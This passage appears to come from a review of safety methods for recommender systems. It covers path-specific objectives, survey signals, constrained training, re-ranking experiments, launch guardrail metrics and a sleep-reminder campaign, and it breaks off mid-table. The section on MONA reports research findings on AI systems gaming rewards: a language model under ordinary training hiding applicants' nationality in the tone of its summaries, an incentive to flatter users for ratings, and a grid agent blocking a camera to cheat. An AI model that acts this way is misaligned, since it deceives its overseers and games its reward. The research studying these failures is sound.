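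*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that frozen models, penalties and path-specific objectives all ignore what users want their preferences to be. Someone might dislike opera but want to learn to like it. The objection is strongest against penalties, which can discourage the system from helping that person do so. A frozen model doesn't penalize the change, but it doesn't reward it either, and it predicts few clicks on opera, so the system would have little reason to recommend any.

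### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues generalize the frozen model. They call part of the world a delicate state if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's political views are an example, since designers may have no ethical way to rank them. Bandwidth use and user loyalty are easier to handle, because an operator may know exactly what bandwidth costs and may not object to a system that earns loyalty through good service.

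A path-specific objective counts the effects of an action on the reward, except for those that pass through the delicate state. The training procedure has four steps:

1. Separate the delicate state, such as preferences, from everything else.
2. Estimate a default course for the delicate state, which is how it would develop if the system took some default action.
3. For each action the system could take, simulate the effects on everything else as usual, but make the delicate state follow its default course.
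4. Train the system to maximize the reward in that simulation.

If *a* is the action, *ā* the default action and *Z* the user's preferences over time, the difference from ordinary training is

ordinary objective = expected reward from *a*, with preferences *Z*(*a*)

path-specific objective = expected reward from *a*, with preferences *Z*(*ā*)

Since *Z*(*ā*) is the same whatever the system does, the system can't increase its reward by changing preferences. Unlike a myopic system, it can still plan many steps ahead for other purposes, such as keeping users loyal.

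Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default course:

| Method | Default course | When it is suitable | Example for a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Preferences as they would develop under another, trusted policy | The operator can simulate users well | Tastes after a year of random recommendations |
| State baseline | Preferences that follow a general rule | The operator knows how preferences usually develop | The usual change in musical taste between 15 and 20 |
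| Fixed state | Preferences that stay the same | The operator expects little change | Tastes at the start of the session |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled. A frozen preference model is an example of the fixed-state method. Whichever method the operator chooses, the estimate must not depend on the system's own action, even indirectly. If the operator forecasts preferences under the policy being trained, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning, with its usual incentive to change users.

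An operator can't measure a path-specific effect over several steps with an experiment alone, because the experiment would have to show people the new feed while their preferences developed as if they had seen the default one. Calculating the effect therefore requires a simulator or further assumptions about users, which carries the same risk of error as a penalty on predicted preference shifts.

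### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a long path or a short one, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can also knock the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, then the task ends | Reward 1, then the task ends |
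| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, then the task ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls into the river | (Not needed) |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 0 + 10 = 10. With a path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as the delicate state and fix it at "on the path". When the agent evaluates barging, it must assume the person will still be in the way afterwards. Barging and then taking the short path is therefore worth 0, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

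Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for cases in which nobody can write the right penalty. In this example a designer could penalize barging, but they use such a penalty only to check the result. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's behavior scores 10 − 11 = −1, and the path-specific agent's scores 1.

The agent still responds to changes it did not deliberately cause. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path and collects a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. Its average reward rose to 1.43 because it took the short path after these accidents.

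They say this flexibility is often desirable, and in many feeds it would be. If a listener discovers jazz through a friend, the recommender should adjust its recommendations. But the agent also walks past a person in the river without helping. Similarly, a recommender with this kind of objective has no incentive to push a healthy user towards videos about extreme dieting, but it may keep showing them to someone who already watches them.

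### A test on simulated news readers

Farquhar and colleagues then used Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, again with ten types of users and ten types of articles. They trained twenty recommenders in parallel for 2,000 steps, with a round of population-based selection every ten steps.

The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommenders to build loyalty. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that determined which recommenders survived. For the fixed state, they calculated that score as if users still had their initial interests. For the policy baseline, they used the interests users would have developed with random recommendations. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's interest in their favorite topic grew slightly at every step.

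Over 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary population-based training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was comparable, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Context swapping slowed the drift at first because it slowed the recommenders' learning. Later it made them more accurate, which increased the drift. An accurate recommender shows users their favorite topic more often, and in this simulation users' interest in a topic grows each time they see it. A small drift early in a test is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail works, since the system may not have learned much yet.

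The method added little training time in the simulation, but it would probably add more on a real platform. The researchers knew the rule by which the simulated users' interests changed, so they could easily calculate what would have happened with random recommendations. A platform would first have to build a model that predicts this for real people.

### When preferences change without an incentive

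Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. It had no incentive to change users, but they still became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore stress that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet.

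Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because many sources already influence people. The experiment on X only partly supports this, since opinions about current events shifted but party identity hardly did. An operator can disprove stability with one clear example of harm, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove it.

The hardest cases are those where the content that suits users best also changes them for the worse. This happens in the version of the toy example where a user of broad taste has a 0.55 chance of clicking on the partisan clip. Even with the user's taste frozen as broad, the clip is worth 0.55 and the digest 0.5, so the system shows the clip and the user turns partisan.

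A penalty can prevent this. With actual clicks as the reward and *γ* = 0.9, showing the clip forever gives a total discounted reward of 0.55 + 7.2 = 7.75, compared with 5 for the digest, so a one-time penalty for making the user partisan has to exceed 2.75. With predicted clicks from a frozen model, the clip's total is 5.5, and a penalty above 0.5 is enough. An operator who combines a frozen model with a penalty can use a much smaller penalty, and a wrong estimate of the gain from changing users does less harm.

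| Method | Protection against user tampering | Protection against a feedback loop | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic training | Good if the influence pays off only after later slates | None | A way to choose between models that doesn't reward long-term influence |
| Context swapping | Partial; failed in the news simulation | None | Many similar groups of users that don't affect each other |
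| Frozen preference model | Good | Little | Click predictions that exclude the effects of earlier recommendations |
| Path-specific objective | Good | Little | A forecast of preferences that doesn't depend on the system's actions |
| Penalty on preference shifts | Good if it outweighs the gain | Good if the user model predicts the drift | An accurate estimate of how far the system changes users |

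None of these methods replaces checking individual items for direct harm.

### Replacing future rewards with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of myopic training without losing all long-term planning. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system maximizes

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. A language app could use this to teach in a sensible order. A teacher might approve an easy exercise because it prepares the student for a harder one, even if the student would rather watch a video. The app would follow the teacher's plan, but training would not reward it for inventing a long-term plan of its own.

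Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control future states or rewards. However, it still has an incentive to make the overseer approve of its current action, and the method can't prevent a system from exploiting its reward within a single step. For example, a chatbot would still benefit from flattering users to get a good rating for one reply.

They tested MONA in three settings, none of them a recommender. In one, a language model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, so using it raised the reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With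 MONA, it made decisions about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

The hidden code came back when a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision and the outcome determined the approval for the summary. The model learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy. An operator who bases approval on whether users returned the next month would make the same mistake, because the system could again gain by changing users.

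Good approval may be hard to automate. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied another of the three settings, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In the original results, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

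Heath replaced the perfect approval with judgments from classifiers trained on examples. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might improve their performance or bring the cheating back.

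Heath proposes content recommendation as a future test and expects the main difficulty to be making approval reflect real value to users instead of engagement. Everitt and colleagues' frozen model already avoids part of that difficulty. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe it as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment, in which the predicted clicks serve as the approval. But predicted clicks still measure engagement, so training on them gives a recommender no incentive to favor a video that the user would later be glad to have watched.

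## Putting limits into a working ranking system

Platform operators can add several kinds of limits to the ranking systems they already run. They can ask users whether they were glad to have watched a video, which click predictions don't measure, and use the answers in ranking. They can also add constraints during training, re-rank particular content, build limits into the app, or refuse to release a version that makes users worse off.

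### Adding survey answers to the objective

Some platforms ask a random sample of users about an item they have just seen, for example whether it was worth their time. Few items ever get an answer, so a model learns to predict what each user would have said. The ranking formula then adds this prediction to the engagement score:

score = engagement score + *w* × predicted chance of a good answer

In the earlier example based on X's weights, a provocative political post scored 0.123 and a photograph of a friend's dog 0.077. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of saying the photograph was worth their time and a 30% chance of saying the same about the political post. The photograph then ranks higher if *w* is above about 0.155.

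*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where five of seven platforms said they used such surveys. The platform chooses at random whom to survey, whereas a small fraction of users accounts for most likes and most clicks on buttons such as "see less". But predictions of the survey answers are rough. One platform reported that they typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers.

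Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, uses survey ratings in its ranking. Every day, randomly chosen users rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict these ratings, partly from the main ranking model's own predictions. The system then modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. When Meta's earlier rules labeled a video as matching a user's interests, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. With the new model, this rose to 63.2%. In tests with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

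This protects users from videos that don't interest them, but not from overuse. Someone still watching at 3 a.m. may truthfully give every video a 5, and some of the extra engagement may be time users didn't mean to spend. An operator worried about lost sleep would have to ask users a different question, preferably the next day.

Outsiders have confirmed little about how well such measures work. The Reels figures come from Meta's own experiments. X's formula lowers a post's score for negative reactions, but Epstein and colleagues found that its ranking still promoted values at odds with users' own. An outside review by the Knight-Georgetown Institute concluded that the use of surveys in ranking is "far from pervasive". The workshop may have given a more favorable impression because the platforms that sent people to it were probably more interested in the subject than most.

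Operators can also use quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer, or change the weights for one kind of content. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that in 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments and shares. In the example from X, removing the term for replies would lower the political post's score from 0.123 to −0.027.

### Constraints during training

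To add a survey term, an operator has to decide how much engagement a good answer is worth. With a constraint, the operator instead sets a minimum or maximum for some outcome, and training works out the price. If *V*₁ is the total main reward under a policy *π*, and *V*₂ to *V*ₘ are other outcomes with minimum levels *C*₂ to *C*ₘ, the problem is to

maximize *V*₁(*π*) subject to *V*ᵢ(*π*) ≥ *C*ᵢ for every *i* from 2 to *m*

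The standard approach combines the goal and the constraints into one expression, the Lagrangian:

*L*(*π*, *λ*) = *V*₁(*π*) + sum over *i* of *λ*ᵢ(*V*ᵢ(*π*) − *C*ᵢ), with every *λ*ᵢ ≥ 0

Each multiplier *λ*ᵢ sets the penalty for violating one constraint. Training alternates between improving the policy with the multipliers fixed and updating the multipliers. A multiplier rises while the policy violates the corresponding constraint and falls, though never below zero, while the policy satisfies it by a margin.

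Suppose an operator wants users to average at most 20 minutes of viewing a day after midnight. Policy A produces 60 minutes of viewing a day, 25 of them after midnight, and policy B produces 54 minutes, 15 of them after midnight. Each policy's score is its total viewing minus *λ* times the number of late-night minutes above 20. Policy A scores 60 − 5*λ* and policy B scores 54 + 5*λ*, so they tie at *λ* = 0.6. When *λ* is lower, the system picks A and exceeds the limit, which makes *λ* rise until the system switches to B and *λ* falls again. An even mix of the two policies meets the limit exactly, with 57 minutes of viewing a day. The multiplier *λ* also measures the trade-off, since each late-night minute avoided reduces total viewing by 0.6 minutes.

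Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has used a related method. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, wanted to increase watch time without losing many shares, downloads and comments. Every video produces some watch time but few produce a share, so a system trained on a weighted sum learns mostly about watch time. They therefore trained one policy, *π*₂, for interactions alone. They then trained a second policy for watch time and limited how far its choices could differ from those of *π*₂. With one such limit, the best policy has the form

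chance of showing a video ∝ (its chance under *π*₂) × e^(*A*/*λ*)

where *A* is the extra watch time that the video is expected to bring, compared with the average. Suppose *π*₂ shows video X 80% of the time and video Y 20%, and *A* is 0 for X and 1 for Y. If *λ* is 10, the new policy still shows X 78% of the time. If *λ* is 0.2, it shows Y 97% of the time.

Cai and colleagues tested four systems for one day, each on 5% of users. The table shows changes compared with the platform's usual model.

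| System | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Separate value estimates, fixed multiplier | +0.283% | −1.075% | −0.519% | −0.773% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.336% | +3.324% | +1.785% | −0.618% |

The two-stage method gained the most watch time and increased shares and downloads. Kuaishou adopted it. Comments still fell, because the method limits the distance between two policies but doesn't guarantee a minimum number of comments. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so the small differences in watch time may be due to chance.

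These constraints protect other kinds of engagement, not users' well-being. The same method could also suit survey answers, which are even rarer than shares. An operator could train the first policy on predicted satisfaction or next-day regret.

Extra constraints add to training time. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) notes that searching for good values of several multipliers takes a long time because each training run is slow. Testing every combination of eight values for three multipliers would take 512 runs. The operator may also need a separate constraint for the heaviest users, since harm to a few people may not show up in an average.

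### Demoting and re-ranking chosen content

Re-ranking is easier to add because it doesn't change the main model. Outsiders can also use it to test guardrails, since a browser extension can reorder a feed without the platform's help.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change the ranking of participants' feeds on X. *Science* published a later version in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Participants saw their normal feed for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'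 feeds. Each of these two groups had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study during the 2024 election campaign.

Demotion cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. Participants' feelings towards the other party became 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding hostile posts made those feelings 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, chance is a less likely explanation than either interval alone suggests. The effects on anger and sadness mentioned earlier appeared while people were using the feed but not in the survey afterwards. All participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and saw at least some political content, so the average user would probably change less.

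In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, randomly assigning 9,386 people to their normal feeds or one of five re-rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. Together, the re-rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees in the gap between feelings towards the two parties. Part of this reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

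| Re-ranker | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | No significant change in polarization |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | Polarization fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | No significant change in polarization; worse experiences |
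| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | No significant change in polarization |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | Polarization fell by 0.044 standard deviations; worse experiences |

The evidence for reduced polarization is suggestive but not strong. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and the effect was significant only at the 5% level. By the simple formula used earlier, detecting an effect of 0.027 would require about 21,500 people per group. Baseline surveys reduce that number, but the estimate may still be somewhat inflated. On the other hand, all five re-rankers moved polarization in the same direction, and the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

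"Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" looks like the best candidate for a platform to try next, since it reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' experiences. Adding news reduced polarization about as much, but lowered an index of positive experiences by 0.068 standard deviations.

An operator can also re-rank according to the state of the user. RankAid, the method that Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues propose for people at risk of suicide, gives each item the score

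max(0, relevance − *αvρ* + *βvτ*)

where *v* is the user's vulnerability, *ρ* the item's risk and *τ* its power to comfort, all between 0 and 1. The weights *α* and *β* were both 0.2 in their main test. Take a bleak film with a relevance of 0.8, *ρ* = 0.9 and *τ* = 0.1, and a comedy with a relevance of 0.6, *ρ* = 0.1 and *τ* = 0.8. For a user with *v* = 0, the bleak film ranks higher. At *v* = 1 its score is 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the comedy, and the order switches at about *v* = 0.67.

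In their simulation, Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues found that harmful films fell from 9.2% of the top ten to zero by *v* = 0.56. NDCG, a measure of how well the ranking puts a user's favorite films near the top, fell from 0.220 to 0.162. At *v* = 1 it was 0.150, 32% below its starting value, a drop they call slight. Raising *v* above 0.56 reduced accuracy without removing any more harmful films, so an operator could cap it there. But the same language model's labels determined both which films to demote and which counted as harmful, so the result shows that the formula removes films with a given label, but not whether this helps anyone in a crisis.

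A real system would also have to estimate *v*. Suppose 50 of 10,000 users are in a crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 45 people in a crisis and about 500 who are not. Showing 500 people a few more comedies does little harm, but this evidence would not justify a drastic measure such as locking accounts. The operator would also hold a very sensitive estimate about every user.

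### Limits and controls in the app

Session limits, resets and feed settings leave more of the decision to the user. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, time limits that people set themselves reduced use, but participants had guidance from the surveys. On most platforms users have to find the settings on their own, and Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use controls over ranking. When people use them, their choices agree well with survey answers and quality scores. An operator that wants a control to protect more than a few users should therefore offer it at a suitable moment, for example after someone has stayed up late three nights in a row.

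A recommender could learn when to discourage a session instead of stopping it at a fixed time. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) combine two modules. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one when a session runs long. They tested the pair on simulated users who choose partly by habit and partly by planning ahead.

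With two engagement modules, users who found most content addictive usually ended up overusing the platform. Replacing one with a discouraging module reduced overuse, but many users eventually left. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into short sessions alternating with healthy activities. Livella and colleagues say this did not sacrifice engagement, but their three-page abstract gives no effect sizes. They also built the negative effects of long sessions into the simulation. The test therefore shows that a module can learn to prevent long sessions when users respond as assumed, but a platform would still need to test it on people.

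A recommender can also abstain. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that a travel app recommend an outing only if

P(benefit − cost of travel ≥ 0) ≥ *α*

where *α* is a confidence threshold, unrelated to the weight in RankAid. If no outing passes, the app recommends nothing. For a feed, the cost could be the sleep or free time that a user gives up. If *α* is 0.5 and no video has more than a 40% chance of being worth that cost at one in the morning, the feed would end there.

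A reset acts on a user's past activity. On X, clearing the record of a user's recent reactions would quickly change the candidate posts, but the user would still follow accounts they found through earlier recommendations. This may be why switching off the algorithm did not reverse its effect in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. A thorough reset should therefore also list those accounts so the user can review them.

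### Guardrail metrics at launch

All of these limits can weaken when engineers change something else in the system. Companies usually test a new version on a random group of users before releasing it to everyone. A guardrail metric is an outcome that must not get much worse in that test.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rules at Spotify. For each guardrail metric, the company sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop it will tolerate. If *δ* is the true change in a metric where higher is better, the test starts from the assumption that *δ* is at or below −margin. The new version passes only if the data reject this assumption:

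pass if the lower end of the confidence interval for *δ* is above −margin

This puts the burden of proof on the new version. Suppose the metric is the share of users who say they spent about as much time on the app as they intended, and the margin is 1 percentage point. The share is 62.0% with the old version and 61.7% with the new one. A one-sided test at the 5% level uses the lower end of a 90% confidence interval:

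| Users per group | 90% confidence interval for the change, in points | Within the margin? | Significant drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −1.1 to +0.5 | Not shown, so release blocked | No |
| 80,000 | −0.7 to +0.1 | Yes | No |
| 320,000 | −0.5 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |

A company that blocked only statistically significant drops would release the new version after the smallest test, which provides the least evidence. In the largest test, the drop is real but smaller than the margin, so a check against the margin alone would not block the release. Spotify therefore also tests every guardrail metric for deterioration, which would detect this drop.

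When there are several guardrails, a new version has to pass all of them. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that this doesn't require a stricter significance level for each test, but it does require more users. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. The company can keep the overall chance at 80% or more by raising the chance of passing each guardrail to 96%, which in this example increases the number of users needed per group from about 29,000 to 54,000.

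People still have to choose the metric and the margin that go into the formula. In Spotify's example, the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, which protects the business from losing listening time. The margin matters as much as the metric, because on a platform with 10 million users, a drop of one percentage point in the share who use the app as they intended affects 100,000 people.

Small drops also add up, so ten releases with a 0.3-point drop each would pass individually but together produce a 3-point drop. As a remedy, Cunningham and colleagues describe withholding all new features from a group of users for six to twelve months and comparing them with everyone else. Platforms already use this method to judge teams.

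### What guardrails cost in engagement

A guardrail's measured effect on engagement depends on how long the test runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook saw the reverse when it removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than others. Launch tests typically last one or two weeks, so a company that relies on them will tend to reject guardrails that would raise engagement later.

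It is uncertain whether demoting hostile posts reduces engagement on X. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In the version published in *Science*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X. According to ScienceBlog, they also saw and liked fewer posts but reacted slightly more often to those they saw. In the test by Stray and colleagues, the re-rankers cut daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but increased it by 19 seconds on X. These changes are small, and the increase on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximize the time users spend there.

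Guardrails against overuse are different because they are meant to reduce use. If a time limit works as it did for Allcott and colleagues' participants, the platform loses 22 minutes per user per day. A company whose launch rules forbid changes that reduce total watch time would block such a limit unless it exempted unwanted minutes, for instance by counting only the time users say they intended to spend.

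### Who chooses the values, and the charge of paternalism

Every re-ranker relies on someone's judgment about which posts are good or bad. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight attitudes from earlier research on threats to democracy. Stray and colleagues chose three of their five re-rankers through a competition with expert judges, and say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. A user may still reasonably ask why academics should decide which outrage is constructive, or which 95 news sources are credible. Leaving the feed alone also involves such choices, because a formula that weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like favors some posts over others.

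Users could choose how their feeds are ranked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Stanford University (2025) presents the method of Piccardi and colleagues as another way users might gain control. But people may choose feeds that are unfair to others. The tweets that participants in Milli and colleagues' study most wanted to see still attacked the other side about as often.

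Critics can also call these guardrails paternalistic because they override people's choices for their own good. The usual reply is that clicks are a poor record of what people want. Uğurel and Yabe point to evidence that people give in to temptation and keep habits even when better options exist. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that chatbots can satisfy users in the moment while weakening their skills and relationships over time.

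This reply is convincing for limits that users would set for themselves in advance, as most of Allcott and colleagues' participants did. It is weaker when the operator only assumes that users would agree. It doesn't apply to someone who would still want hostile political posts after reflection. Demoting those posts may protect other people or democratic institutions, but the operator has to defend it on those grounds, not as a service to that user.

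Demoting a post is a milder intervention than removing it, because users who scroll far enough can still see it. But demotion is harder to notice. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience on X, even though they had agreed to take part in a study. On an ordinary platform, users would be even less likely to realize that someone had changed the ranking of political posts, so they would need a notice and an off switch to be able to object.

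## Checking that a guardrail works after release

Launch tests usually end after a week or two, but a guardrail's effect can change later as users get used to it and the recommender learns from their reactions. A guardrail that looks obviously helpful can also make things worse. Luo and colleagues document a campaign that was intended to get people to go to bed but kept them up.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

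One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, had 28 celebrities record videos of under 30 seconds. In each one, the celebrity told viewers in a friendly tone that it was late and time to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of its registered users:

score = usual score + *b*, between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user has received one reminder

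The platform did not disclose *b*. The boost made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and nobody received more than one boosted video. An average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues analyzed 200,000 users who were active on the first day, half of them from the boosted group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The researchers then followed both groups for eight more weeks. The first row of the table differs slightly from these percentages because it uses weekly totals instead of daily averages.

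| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| Week 1 afterwards | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| Week 4 | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| Week 6 | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| Week 8 | +3.60% | No significant change |

The late-night result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The daily analysis treats each user's eight days as separate observations, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. But the weekly analysis has only one observation per user, and its late-night effect in the campaign week is still about 15 times its standard error. The evidence on total use is weaker, and the effect in some later weeks is significant only at the 10% level.

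### The average effect and the effect on people reached

Only 18.48% of the boosted group received a reminder. About a third of all users never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and for many others the boost was not enough to get a reminder into the feed. In the control group, 2.26% received one through the ordinary ranking. The boost therefore changed whether about 16.22% of users received a reminder, and the 14.75% figure averages their response over all users.

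If the boost affected people only through the reminders, its effect on those it reached is

difference in late-night use / difference in exposure = 0.0574 / 0.1622 = 0.354

in standard deviations of late-night use. Luo and colleagues express this as a rise of 92.85%, which is easy to misread. The percentage compares the extra use of the people reached with the average late-night use of the whole sample, including those who never used the app at night. People whom the boost reached had the app open after 1 a.m., so they probably used it at night far more than average anyway. If their usual late-night use was three times the average, the reminder raised it by about 31%.

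The 14.75% is the right figure for a decision about the whole campaign, because the operator can choose whom to target but not who will be awake. An operator that counted only delivered reminders would have seen an eightfold increase over the control group and might have called the campaign a success.

### Did the system discover a taste for celebrities?

Luo and colleagues think the campaign's reminders broke a feedback loop in which the recommender underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and so rarely showed them any. In their explanation, some users responded well to seeing a celebrity, so the system showed them more related content and they stayed longer. The researchers call this forced exploration.

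In their model, *θ* is the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, and *m* is the share the system currently thinks is best. Changing the policy has a cost, so the system changes it only if

*ω* × |*θ* − *m*| > *Δ*

where *ω* is the weight it gives to new evidence and *Δ* is the smallest change worth making. Suppose *θ* is 0.30, *m* is 0.10 and *Δ* is 0.05. If ordinary use gives *ω* = 0.1, the estimate moves by only 0.02 and the feed stays the same. If the reactions to a reminder raise *ω* to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.10. The system doubles the share of celebrity content to 20%, and the share stays there after the campaign ends.

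Random assignment shows that the campaign increased late-night use, but not why. The researchers could not observe the ranking model, so they looked for signs of learning in its recommendations and in what people watched.

The study's best evidence is that the feed changed. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain a larger share of recommendations, and the changes lasted for weeks. However, games gained the most, with a relative increase of 3.89% over the eight weeks after the campaign, compared with 0.58% for celebrity entertainment. This would be odd if the system were responding to a new interest in celebrities. The ranking model also takes the time of day into account, so people who stay up later may see more games because the platform shows more games then. The extra late-night use could therefore have caused the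 new mix of videos, rather than resulted from it.

Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had the most left to learn about them. The estimates fit this pattern, but they add little evidence because none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When users were split into five groups, from those who had seen the most celebrity content to those who had seen the least, its share of recommendations rose by 1.13% in the second group and 1.71% in the third. It fell by 0.05% in the first group and rose by 0.62% in the last two.

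Another possible explanation is that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity content. The researchers therefore calculated the share of recommended videos that people went on to watch. It rose in almost every category, and the rise was not significantly related to how closely the category was linked to celebrities, which counts against this explanation. The campaign may still have made people like the app more in general, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not re-rank, stayed the same, but people could come to like short videos more without watching more live streams.

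Habit is a harder explanation to rule out. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people who had been paid to cut their phone use were still using their phones less when measured weeks after the payments stopped. A week of later nights could also have made late nights more habitual, and the effect would then fade gradually, as it did here. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than change the mix of categories, but this argument depends on the strength of the category evidence.

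Forced exploration is therefore plausible but unproven. The size of the effect is hard to account for under any explanation, because the platform boosted at most one short video per person. One video can hardly have improved anyone's feed much by itself, so if learning was the cause, the system must have begun to adapt within days.

### Penalties that treat preferences as fixed

A guardrail can also fail by having no effect. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* as showing that fixed penalties on problematic content can fail or even increase long-term harm when users' preferences change, but the paper supports a narrower claim.

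In its model, the recommender never shows harmful items, but users can find them elsewhere. A user accepts a recommendation with probability *p*. Otherwise the user picks something independently, and that choice is harmful with probability *q*. The operator rewards clicks and penalizes harm with a weight *λ*:

score = *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*)*q* = *p*(1 + *λq*) − *λq*

If the user's preferences are fixed, recommendations cannot change *q*. The best policy is then the one with the highest *p*, whatever the value of *λ*, so increasing the penalty would not change which items the system recommends.

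When preferences change, *q* depends on what the system recommends. The model assumes that each choice draws the user's tastes towards the chosen item. Suppose a user likes calorie-counting videos slightly more than baking videos, and the harmful items are videos about extreme dieting. With invented numbers, the long-run results might be:

| Recommended videos | *p* | *q* | Chance of a harmful choice | Score with *λ* = 100 |
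|---|---|---|---|---|
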